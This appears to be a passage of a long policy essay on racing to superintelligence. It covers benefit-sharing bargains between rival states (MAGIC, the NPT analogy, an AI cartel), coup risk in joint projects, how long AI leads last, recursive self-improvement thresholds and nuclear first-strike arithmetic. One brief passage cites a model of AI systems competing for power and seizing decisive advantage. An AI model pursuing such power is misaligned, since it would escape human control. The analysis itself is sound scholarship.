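Threats can make a state afraid to build superintelligence, but they give it nothing in return for holding back. People who favour joint development think rivals will hold back for long only if they also expect a share of what the technology produces. A state that expects to come second and get nothing has little to lose by cheating.

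*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In one chapter, Karl Mueller discusses how a state can avert attacks on its AI projects, partly by offering rewards. He thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. A country that received its whole share in advance could keep it and start racing.

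### How large a share is enough?

Suppose the winner of the race between Arvia and Belmar gains 100 and the loser gets nothing. Belmar is behind and has a 30% chance of winning, so racing is worth 30 to it on average, and it prefers a guaranteed share only if the share is larger than 30. Arvia's 70% chance is worth 70, so Arvia won't give up more than 30, and no split makes both better off than racing.

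If the race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, racing is worth 24 to Belmar (0.8 × 0.3 × 100) and 56 to Arvia, so both gain from sharing if Belmar gets between 24 and 44. The last row of the table assumes that a catastrophe would also destroy 50 of what each country already has.

| | Belmar wants more than | Arvia would give less than |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of catastrophe | 30 | 30 |
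| 20% risk, and both get nothing | 24 | 44 |
| 20% risk, and each also loses 50 | 14 | 54 |

Accounting for the risk of catastrophe lowers the share Belmar will accept, but it raises the share Arvia is willing to offer by more. A deal is possible even if only one of them takes the danger seriously. If Arvia sees no risk and Belmar sees a 20% risk, both still prefer any share for Belmar between 24 and 30 to racing. But overconfidence can prevent a deal. If Belmar wrongly puts its chance of beating Arvia at 60%, it will value racing at 48, which is more than Arvia would give.

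The figures in the table depend on the bargain being safe and Belmar getting its share. If a joint project had a 5% chance of a catastrophe that left both with nothing, the range in the second row would shrink to between about 25 and 41. A promised share of 40 is worth only 24 to Belmar if it sees a 60% chance of receiving it. Belmar has reason to doubt the promise when the other side may become strong enough to break it.

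The two countries also have to be able to divide the gains. They could easily divide money or new medicines, but command of a system that could overpower either of them would be much harder to divide. A plan for sharing therefore has to specify who commands the system as well as who gets the proceeds.

### Three designs

Three proposals for joint development and shared gains take different approaches. The first is a single international project called MAGIC. The second copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear power. The third, the multi-sovereign deterrence plan, combines an international project with the threats in MAIM.

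| | MAGIC | Technology for restraint | Multi-sovereign deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds? | One international project | The leading state | An international body, at a few monitored sites |
| Who votes? | The proposal gives no voting rule | Nobody, since the two states bargain directly | Member states, and a minority can force a halt |
| Who receives? | All countries that sign | The trailing state gets some of the leader's discoveries | Members, with quotas that reflect population and need |
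| What happens to defectors? | They lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them | The leader stops sharing, or the trailing state starts racing again | They lose access to AI, and other members may disable or attack their data centres |

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a joint project that would be the only place in the world developing advanced AI. Member countries would require cloud companies to refuse any other training run above a limit on computing power. The suggested limit was $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, and MAGIC would lower it as training methods improved. The project would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones and expand slowly, stopping whenever it couldn't show that the next step was safe.

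The first benefits would be scientific discoveries, such as medical treatments, which are easy to share because giving the information to another country costs almost nothing. Later systems might do much of the world's work, and members would then have to divide the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues want this done equitably, but they don't give a formula or address political feasibility. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposes democratic oversight, with world leaders and AI experts deciding when new work is safe. If Arvia's leader wanted to go ahead and Belmar's didn't, someone's vote would have to count for more.

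Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a working note from January 2026, suggests that a small group of democracies found the project, each with votes in proportion to its ownership stake. The model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat proves that several countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. Under Intelsat's weighted voting, the United States began with about 61% of the votes, and the Soviet Union stayed out and later set up its own satellite organisation.

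An AI project without China would have the same weakness, because the rival whose restraint mattered most would have no share of the gains. Mueller suggests such a project might still reassure Beijing a little if Beijing thought America's allies would restrain Washington.

### Why share technology instead of money?

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper, study the NPT bargain with a mathematical model. President Kennedy warned in the early 1960s that the number of nuclear states could grow enormously within a decade. About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons, yet only nine have them. Stafford and Trager give some of the credit to help with civilian nuclear power, along with other causes such as American promises to defend allies. (Critics of this help think it also spread knowledge useful for making weapons.)

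In the model, a leader and a laggard do research over many periods. Their discoveries arrive by chance and build up, and some turn out to harm everyone. The first to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world gets a large reward, and the other suffers a loss. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stays out of the race.

Money is a poor way to persuade the laggard not to race. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can keep the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share. Stafford and Trager find that sharing discoveries can work even when neither side can perfectly check what the other is doing.

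When small advances in AI are worth little, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are worth more and being first matters a great deal, the leader will make a deal only if the laggard is close enough to pose a threat. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to make China an offer once American victory is certain, because by then China would no longer pose a threat. It also suggests that export controls could make a bargain harder to reach if they widened America's lead too much.

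However, the model's bargain restrains only the state that is behind. The leader, Arvia, can keep working towards the most powerful AI, much as the NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while they promised to negotiate disarmament. Belmar would get useful technology and fewer accidents, but if Arvia eventually built superintelligence, Belmar would be at its mercy. Mutual restraint would have to limit Arvia too.

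The bargain also needs technology that is safe to share. A country can run nuclear power stations without having a bomb, and inspectors can watch the steps between the two. It is harder to find discoveries that would improve Belmar's hospitals without bringing the country closer to superintelligence.

### Sharing the off switch

Under the multi-sovereign plan, an international body would gradually move most of the world's advanced AI chips to a few monitored sites and develop AI there. Members would share the resulting technology and regain more control over computing power for approved uses as the situation became safer. The plan takes its structure from the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Setting that up took little more than two years from the first announcement in May 1950, but cheating was less dangerous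 in that case because no member could have used a secret steel mill to take over the others.

Member states could also stop the body they had created. The plan suggests that any group of about 30% of members should be able to switch off computing anywhere in the system. With 20 members and one vote each, any six could do it, so a country that wanted to protect a forbidden project would need 15 members, including itself, not to vote for a shutdown.

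If hospitals and factories came to depend on the system, the low threshold would let six members demand larger quotas by threatening to shut it down. A higher threshold would make this blackmail harder, but it would also make it easier for a large bloc to protect its own project.

As a last resort, a member could attack the data centres. Only countries with suitable weapons could threaten to do this, and only nuclear powers could threaten the United States or China with much hope of surviving the response. Most members would therefore have to rely on their votes.

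### The AI cartel

In the sixth chapter of the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel". They think ordinary arms control won't work for AI because civilian and military systems are too alike. Inspectors would have to see so much that they would learn military and commercial secrets.

They suggest that the leading states and companies agree to make military AI easy to recognise. Members could require digital marks in military systems, separate chips or networks for them, and regular audits. The cartel would impose stricter rules on outsiders than on its own members, and countries that wanted its advanced military AI would have to accept its standards. One model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. The group kept India from buying sensitive technology until 2008, when it granted India an exemption.

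Companies might join the cartel because governments are large customers and exclusion would be expensive. American chemical firms could have lost $600 million a year if the United States had stayed out of the treaty banning chemical weapons. The same motive could also lead big AI companies to use the cartel to keep out smaller competitors, a risk that Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge.

The cartel would neither stop anyone from building superintelligence nor share out the gains. Vaynman and Volpe also say in a footnote that it depends on the first mover not gaining an advantage massive enough to eliminate its adversaries, since cheating would then be too tempting. Many people in this debate reject that assumption. The proposal therefore fits the slow competition that Mazarr expects much better than the sudden victory that Aschenbrenner and the advocates of MAIM have in mind.

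### What other countries would get

Most countries have no company close to building superintelligence. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three things that richer countries could share with them: resources, access to AI systems, and profits. Resources such as chips would give a country the most independence, but it could also use them to break a ban. Sharing profits avoids that danger but leaves all the decisions to the richer countries. Access falls in between, since a country can use the system for its own purposes but the owner can cut it off.

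Several proposals would create a body to share AI's benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that could acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves poorly, somewhat as the vaccine alliance Gavi promotes immunisation. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) still found no systematic arrangement of this kind. They warn that AI's current path could exclude billions of people, especially in the "Global Majority" (roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East).

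Without such an arrangement, countries get whatever the market and the great powers offer. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects who benefits from AI. Washington wants its allies to buy American chips and models, and Chinese companies give many of their models away. Both spread useful technology, but neither gives the recipients a say in how superintelligence is developed.

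Wiaterek and Snoeij mention one alternative, a windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes another, in which investors around the world could own shares in the companies building AGI. Shareholders have a legal claim to profits, which is better than relying on charity. But poor countries can't afford many shares, and the company's home government could tax the profits, change the rules or take the company over.

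A country's share of the gains will probably depend on how much others need it. The Netherlands has leverage because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Countries with plenty of electricity can bargain over data centres, and any country that refused to sign a ban might become a refuge for developers trying to avoid it. Members of the ban therefore have a reason to reward countries for signing, though a threat to host those developers isn't very convincing from a country with no chips or spare power.

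Under the multi-sovereign plan, France, Britain and the European Union would use such leverage together. They would start a coalition that anyone could join, combine their positions in the supply chain, and make their nuclear forces harder to disable. They would also announce in advance what kinds of AI development they would regard as a threat. This might get Washington's attention, but a nuclear warning to an ally could destroy the trust that a joint project needs.

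Selectorate theory suggests a bleaker outlook for countries with nothing to bargain with. Just as a ruler rewards the supporters he needs, an international project has reason to share its gains with the Netherlands, which makes advanced chipmaking machines, and much less reason to share them with Malawi. Even the Dutch could lose their leverage if AI helped others build the same machines. Weak countries therefore do best by getting firm commitments early, while the leaders still need their cooperation or don't know who will win.

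Like oil revenue, money from a generous international fund could enrich a poor country and still make its ruler less dependent on its people. Paying citizens directly would reduce this problem, although the ruler might then tax the payments.

### A joint project as something to seize

MAGIC would end the race by giving one organisation exclusive access to the most powerful technology in the world, and Forethought thinks exclusive access is one of the conditions that make a coup more likely. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate groups and could go to prison for revealing secrets. These rules would make theft harder, but would also make it harder to notice or report a hidden loyalty.

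Forethought tentatively supports an international project, but lists concentration of power, bureaucracy and worse decisions among its disadvantages compared with well-regulated private companies. Forethought also wrote its note to prepare for a sudden change in political mood that might lead leaders to set up a project quickly. Rules written in a hurry could last for a very long time if they governed the first superintelligence.

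International control makes a joint project safer in one respect than a secret national one. If Arvia and Belmar both had to approve every important instruction, Arvia's president couldn't use the system alone. Belmar's engineers would be watching, and they would have no reason to be loyal to him.

But the two presidents could agree to let each other use the system to replace soldiers and officials at home. Neither would become a threat to the other abroad, so neither would have a strong reason to object. The agreement between the two states would still hold, but both populations would lose their leverage over their rulers. Shares of votes or profits don't prevent this as long as the presidents control them. Legislatures and courts in each country would need to know what instructions the system was given and have their own power to block them.

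A body that only enforced a ban would be less valuable to seize, because it would have no superintelligence of its own. It would still be worth corrupting, because someone who controlled the inspectors could approve his own secret project while they shut down everyone else's.

A ban might also eventually lead to a joint project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions, and one is the creation of a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments would still have to decide who should control that project, but the ban would give them more time to do so.

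### Would a ban freeze today's ranking?

The same proposed agreement would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly to countries that hadn't joined. Countries that already had the chips would keep their advantage. Many governments would see this as similar to the NPT, which permanently divided the world into countries that had tested a nuclear weapon by 1967 and countries that were supposed never to have one.

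A limit on AI can also narrow the gap between countries. If the United States had to stop at a certain level, others could keep improving until they reached it. That would depend on their access to chips and the best permitted models. A limit that guaranteed every member this access would probably make countries more equal in AI, while one paired only with export controls would mostly protect the leaders.

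Without a ban, the ranking of countries could also become permanent, because a country that won a decisive advantage could keep all the others behind forever. A trailing country might therefore reasonably prefer an unfair agreement that it could later renegotiate.

### Why not spread control widely?

If central control is dangerous, an obvious remedy is to let many countries and companies have superintelligence. Supporters of central control reply that this creates more chances for disaster. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the others. With ten projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. The risks wouldn't actually be independent, since projects copy one another's methods. Several projects might also find one another's mistakes, but competition might make them hurry more.

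Misuse is a further problem. If many people had AI that could design new weapons, an attacker would need only one that worked, so defenders would have to prepare for every kind of attack. Releasing two engineered diseases may be much easier than being ready for two at once. Preventing such attacks could require close surveillance of laboratories and computers everywhere, which would give the people running it a great deal of central power.

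Attack may not remain easier than defence, because AI could also find security flaws before criminals do or speed up vaccine production. But the case for distributing superintelligence widely depends on defence keeping up in every important area, which is a lot to assume.

There are options between one project and hundreds. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though they warn that this would make security harder. Alternatively, a single project could train the most capable models and license them to many companies, which would adapt and sell them under common rules. This would spread the profits and everyday uses, but whoever controlled the original models could still withdraw the licences.

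### Could concentrated control go well?

A minority of people who write about AI safety think control by one person or a small group could turn out well. They assume that most people care at least a little about strangers. Today a ruler has to give up money or security to act on that concern, but with superintelligence he might have to give up almost nothing. In the earlier example, revenue rose from 100 to 10,000, so a ruler who kept 99% could still give away as much as his country's entire previous revenue.

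They also think that past rulers did much of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance. A ruler with no rivals wouldn't need to terrorise anyone to stay in power, and an honest superintelligent adviser could have told Mao that his policies would cause a famine. They argue that a fairly decent person would probably become a better one given centuries of safety and good advice. One defender of this view puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%, and thinks competition among several owners of superintelligent systems would be more dangerous.

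This is a guess about circumstances no human has been in. The people most likely to gain sole control will also have won a struggle for it, and such struggles favour the ruthless. And a ruler who doesn't want honest advice can tell his AI system to stop giving it.

Even a kind ruler would leave everyone else dependent on his kindness. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A rich population under a generous owner of superintelligence would be unfree in this sense, and it would have no way to correct him if he changed his mind. He could also order his AI systems to build successors that enforced his rules after his death.

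## Does the first to build superintelligence gain lasting control?

If Belmar could match Arvia's superintelligence six months later, and Arvia could do nothing decisive in the meantime, Arvia's president would gain much less from racing. He might still want machines that obeyed him at home, but he couldn't expect to rule Belmar with them. Belmar would also have less to fear from coming second. Most of the arguments for racing, restraint and threats depend on the winner gaining more than a temporary lead.

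People use the word "lead" for very different things. One company leads another if its best model scores higher this month. The United States leads China if American companies have models that Chinese companies can't yet match. A decisive advantage requires that a government be able to ignore a rival's nuclear missiles, and neither kind of lead would allow that.

### How a small lead could grow

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains an example in which a fixed head start turns into an enormous gap. Suppose a country's output at time $t$ is $e^{t^2}$. Its growth rate is then $2t$, so growth keeps speeding up. The leader follows the same curve but is one unit of time ahead, so its output is $e^{(t+1)^2}$. The leader's size relative to its rival is

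$$\frac{e^{(t+1)^2}}{e^{t^2}} = e^{2t+1}.$$

If growth were steady instead, with output of $e^t$, the ratio would be $e^{t+1}/e^t = e$, or about 2.7, at every point in time.

| Time | Leader's relative size if growth speeds up | Leader's relative size if growth is steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 148 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1,097 | 2.7 |

The rival reaches every level the leader reached, exactly one unit of time later. The gap in size grows only because each unit of time brings more growth than the last. Being a year behind therefore matters little when change is slow and a great deal when it is fast.

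The example assumes that growth keeps accelerating, that both countries follow the same curve, and that neither copies, trades with or attacks the other. If the rival copied enough to halve its lag, the leader would be about 16 times as large at time 2, instead of 148 times. If both countries eventually stopped growing at the same size, the rival would reach that size one unit of time after the leader, and the gap would close.

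Steady growth can also open a large gap if one country grows faster than the other. If the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year between 1950 and 2020 instead of about 3%, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. But a gap that takes 70 years to open gives a rival plenty of time to respond.

A leader might not need growth to keep it ahead forever, because it could use a temporary lead to take things that others would want later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions scarce minerals, the best sites for power stations, and solar farms on the high seas or in space. The leader could also file huge numbers of patents, or shape international rules while it had the most influence. Working solar farms in space would be hard to dislodge, so they would give a more lasting advantage than patents, which are worth little in countries that refuse to enforce them.

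### Attacking before the lead closes

A leader could also attack while it was ahead. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of this in a draft paper. They wrote it about AI systems that compete for power with one another, but the reasoning also applies to states. The leader wins if

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}.$$

Suppose Belmar is seven months behind Arvia and would need another three months to build a defence once it had its own superintelligence. Arvia wins if it can prepare and carry out a decisive attack within those ten months. Otherwise, Belmar is safe.

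In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the average lag is 60, an attack takes about 6 and a defence about 3, and the leader almost certainly wins. In another, the lag is 15, an attack takes about 30 and a defence about 3, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%. If attacks are faster than defences, any lag is enough for the leader to win. They think attacks may be faster in hacking when neither side has invested much, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. With enough investment, a defender might find and fix nearly all the flaws.

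In the model, Belmar begins its defence only after it has superintelligence. A real government could start earlier, as soon as it became worried. It might already have nuclear weapons as a defence.

### Why rivals might catch up

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing a technology first matters as much as using it widely. As Jackson describes it, Ding distinguishes a sprint to invent very capable AI from a marathon to spread it through the economy. The marathon takes years, because firms have to reorganise their work and train people before they see much benefit. Ding and Allan Dafoe also argue, from the history of electricity, that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly but slowly, and mostly help countries whose industries are already good at using them.

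Jackson adds that AI will cause accidents and disruption, so its benefit should be measured after subtracting those losses. Suppose Arvia gets advanced AI two years before Belmar. Both gain 10 units a year from it, but Arvia loses 4 a year to accidents while Belmar, which prepared better, loses 1. Arvia is ahead at first, but Belmar's total net gain catches up six years after Arvia started.

The diffusion argument works well for AI as a tool that people have to learn to use. It is weaker for superintelligence, which, unlike electricity, could do much of the work of redesigning factories itself. A military lead might also need only a few users, because a country doesn't have to adopt the technology throughout its economy before it can disable a rival's radar. Diffusion is probably a better guide to who will be rich in 2045 than to whether someone could win a war in the first year.

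Copying is another way to catch up. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, which can be much cheaper than discovering the same abilities from scratch. But this requires access to the better model, so a government that kept its superintelligence secret would prevent it. Rivals would then have to steal the system or learn its methods from spies and departing staff. People who judge by how easily today's public products are copied may therefore underestimate how long future leads would last.

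A lead that grows slowly also gives rivals time to respond, as Katzke and Futerman point out, but only if they notice it. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can begin to amplify itself before anyone can see it speeding up. A rival watching only for sudden jumps in published results might respond too late.

### How long leads last now

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

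These figures count models rather than companies, so a company that replaced its own best model would still be in front. They also leave out unreleased systems. Still, they are good evidence that no company has yet turned a lead in published models into a lasting one.

Open-weight models are close behind too. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But having a model isn't enough to match the company that made it, because running millions of copies takes a great many chips.

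The American lead over China has lasted longer than any company's lead. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to another Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months. In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

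The best US and Chinese models score almost the same on LiveBench, a test made up of questions, puzzles and tasks. By October 2026 the best Chinese model was only 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, though only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. But a percentage on one test can't be converted into months. If most good models score in the low eighties, a developer could spend half a year gaining two points.

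The most recent estimate, however, is that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Ahmed (2026) reports it in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and names American export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

This evidence seems most consistent with a lag of roughly seven to nine months. That estimate applies to published models and is little help in judging which country could use AI better in a war. Qian thinks Americans often judge China's position on other grounds, mistaking its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

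A lead can compound even if the lag stays constant, as it does in the growth example. If each month brings more progress than the last, a country can stay seven months behind the leader while the difference in what the two can do becomes enormous. China's lag hasn't grown much in three years, but whether the lead compounds also depends on whether AI progress will keep accelerating.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

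Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the best recent attempt to answer this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in the number of researchers or chips, and they call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

New ideas tend to get harder to find, so the acceleration sustains itself only if the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research is strong enough to overcome this. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and the product has to be greater than 1:

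- *How much progress extra research buys.* They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI methods have both been tripling each year, so this is 1.
- *How much more capable AI gets as methods improve.* They estimate this at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to Epoch's index.
- *How much more research gets done for each extra point.* There is almost no direct evidence for this, so they work out how large it would have to be.

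Since $1 \times 6.5 \times x$ has to exceed 1, $x$ must be above about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. A year's improvement in methods adds about 7 points, which at that rate would make research nearly three times as productive. That is close to the yearly tripling of effort that has so far required more people and more chips.

The current figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would make them more than nine times as productive.

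Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Labour is also only part of what research needs, so faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the effect of each new point has been growing, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out models crossing it soon.

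Much of the evidence for a strong effect comes from the companies themselves:

| Self-reported figure | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's engineers say AI makes them about 4 times as productive | People may misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI |
| Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code isn't necessarily more progress |
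| Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models | Choosing well between options is only part of research |
| OpenAI's share of research computing spent on internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months | The share may have started out tiny, and it measures use, not results |

A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times, also by the workers' own estimates. Such estimates call for caution, because when Joel Becker and colleagues measured the effect of early-2025 AI on experienced software developers, they found that the AI made the developers less productive. AI has improved a lot since then, and all the self-reported figures show gains, but none measures how much faster the next model arrives.

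Several things could stop the loop even if it passed the threshold. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and some methods work only at a large scale. The parts of the work that AI can't improve would also start to limit overall progress. If two steps in training a model each use half the computing power and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, training still needs half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect some accelerations to be temporary. They also think acceleration is more likely to come first in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer quickly.

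An acceleration wouldn't necessarily favour the leader either. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between developers could become large differences in power. But in the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements that organisations share can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. If progress depended on such sharing, a leader that cut itself off to protect its secrets would slow itself down. If one company or country could sustain the loop alone, secrecy would slow it much less, and the gap could grow as it does in the growth example.

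### A lead over a nuclear-armed country

Even a country 150 times as rich as its rival would hesitate to attack if it expected to lose its largest cities. Nuclear powers keep second-strike forces, such as missile submarines, so that an attacker would expect such losses.

An attacker has to stop almost all of its rival's warheads. Suppose Belmar has 200 warheads and Arvia's first strike has a 95% chance of destroying each one. About ten survive. If Arvia's missile defences then stop 90% of those, one gets through on average. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that at least one lands is about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, Arvia would have to cut each warhead's chance of getting through from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20,000.

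In reality, the warheads wouldn't survive or fail independently of each other, which could help either side. A submarine that Arvia failed to find would still have all its missiles. But a new sensor that could find one submarine might find them all, and a flaw in Belmar's command system might disable its whole force at once. Arvia couldn't fully test any of this without starting the war.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, missile defence could remove the fear of retaliation even without a perfect first strike, and a country that expected its rival to develop such defences might attack first. Effective defences would probably take a long time to build, even with superintelligent designers, because they would need sensors, interceptors and realistic tests. AI would probably speed up research less, the same paper argues, in fields that need slow or expensive experiments.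 Belmar could also see much of the construction and respond with more warheads or decoys.

Hacking would be quicker and harder to detect, and AI research may accelerate first in software, so hacking is the most likely way for a lead of a few months to become decisive. However, nuclear powers have long planned for their forces losing contact with the government. British missile submarines each carry a sealed letter in a safe, beyond the reach of hackers, with the prime minister's instructions for that situation.

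Today's leads therefore seem far from enough to give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. That would take either a very fast acceleration that reached the physical world, or a weakness in the rival's command system that the rival couldn't fix in time. Neither is impossible, and a government can't easily rule out such a weakness in its own systems.

Nuclear weapons also protect a country from some losses better than others. Belmar could credibly threaten to retaliate if Arvia invaded, but a threat of nuclear war over a solar farm in orbit or a trade rule would be much less credible. Arvia could become dominant through a long series of such steps, none of them worth a war.

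Arvia's own citizens have no submarines to deter their president. A lead that Belmar could survive, or close within a year, might still give him enough time to replace the people who could remove him from office, and Belmar's catching up wouldn't reinstate them.

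## Does the expectation that rivals will race force a state to race?

Belmar has to decide whether to race before anyone knows how long a lead would last, and without knowing what Arvia will choose or what it would do with a victory. Many advocates of racing think a government that expects its rival to race has to race too, and most of the published models support this. Some advocates also think a government should race even if it expects its rival to hold back, but in these models that is true only if the danger is small compared with the prize.

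### How states that want peace can end up racing

A state that tries to make itself safer often makes its neighbours less safe, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Suppose Arvia builds a data centre to protect its computer networks. Belmar can't tell whether Arvia will also use it to look for flaws in Belmar's missile command, so it builds one too. Arvia takes this as proof that Belmar was hostile all along, although neither wanted to attack the other.

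Robert Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because a model that finds security flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. Jervis also uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that a state is more likely to cooperate when it loses little if the other side exploits it, gains little by exploiting the other side, and expects the other side to cooperate. Models of the AI race mostly assign numbers to these same losses, gains and expectations.

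Better information could ease the security dilemma, since Arvia and Belmar might both relax if each knew the other's intentions. The commitment problem is harder, because it can arise even between states that understand each other perfectly. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise to leave him alone. The threat of later punishment can deter cheating between people who deal with each other repeatedly, but it doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

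A race to superintelligence could have the same problem. Suppose Arvia's president sincerely promises to share the gains if Belmar drops out. He can't bind whoever leads Arvia after it wins, even if that is still him. That leader could keep everything, and Belmar couldn't stop him. Belmar knows this, so it acts on what it expects Arvia to do after winning, whatever Arvia says now.

The comparison with the gunslingers is weaker if the loser would survive. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon himself doubts that AI would let a country escape nuclear retaliation, and so doubts that reaching AGI first is worth a dangerous race. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If a nuclear-armed loser would be equally secure, it could still punish a winner that broke its promises.

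Racing also differs from shooting someone in the back because it endangers the state that races. Fearon points out that the ability to strike first creates a commitment problem if it improves the attacker's odds. But if it makes total victory and total defeat both more likely, it can make war less attractive to both sides, because states care most about survival. Racing to superintelligence probably has both effects, since it improves a state's odds of beating its rival and makes the state more likely to lose control of what it builds.

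### The first model, and what rivals should know about each other

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team in the model has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care builds powerful AI first. The more careful the winner, the more likely its AI is to be safe, and an unsafe AI is a disaster for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams, or making the teams more hostile to one another, can make disaster more likely.

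They also found that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and one another's skill. Suppose there are two teams, each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, and a team gains nothing from a safe AI that the other builds. If nobody knows anyone's skill, each team does best to set its care at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If everyone's skill is public, the stronger team does best to set its care equal to its lead in skill. If it were any more careful, the weaker team could win by taking less care and still have some chance of building a safe AI. The lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

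This result is a reason to be wary of telling close rivals exactly how close they are. It is not a reason to keep out inspectors, because learning that a rival has stopped is different from learning how good its systems are. (An inspection might reveal both, though.)

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about openness and speed. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states don't know how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it makes developers cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues' result supports this worry, at least when the race is close. Kreps is more concerned that states will miscalculate and go to war, which Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out.

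### When racing pays whatever the rival does

Every team in that first model is trying to win, so the model can't show whether anyone would rather hold back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two countries that choice. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them gets there first. The model has four quantities:

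- $A$ is what the first country to reach AGI gains.
- $B$ is what the second country gains, which is less than $A$.
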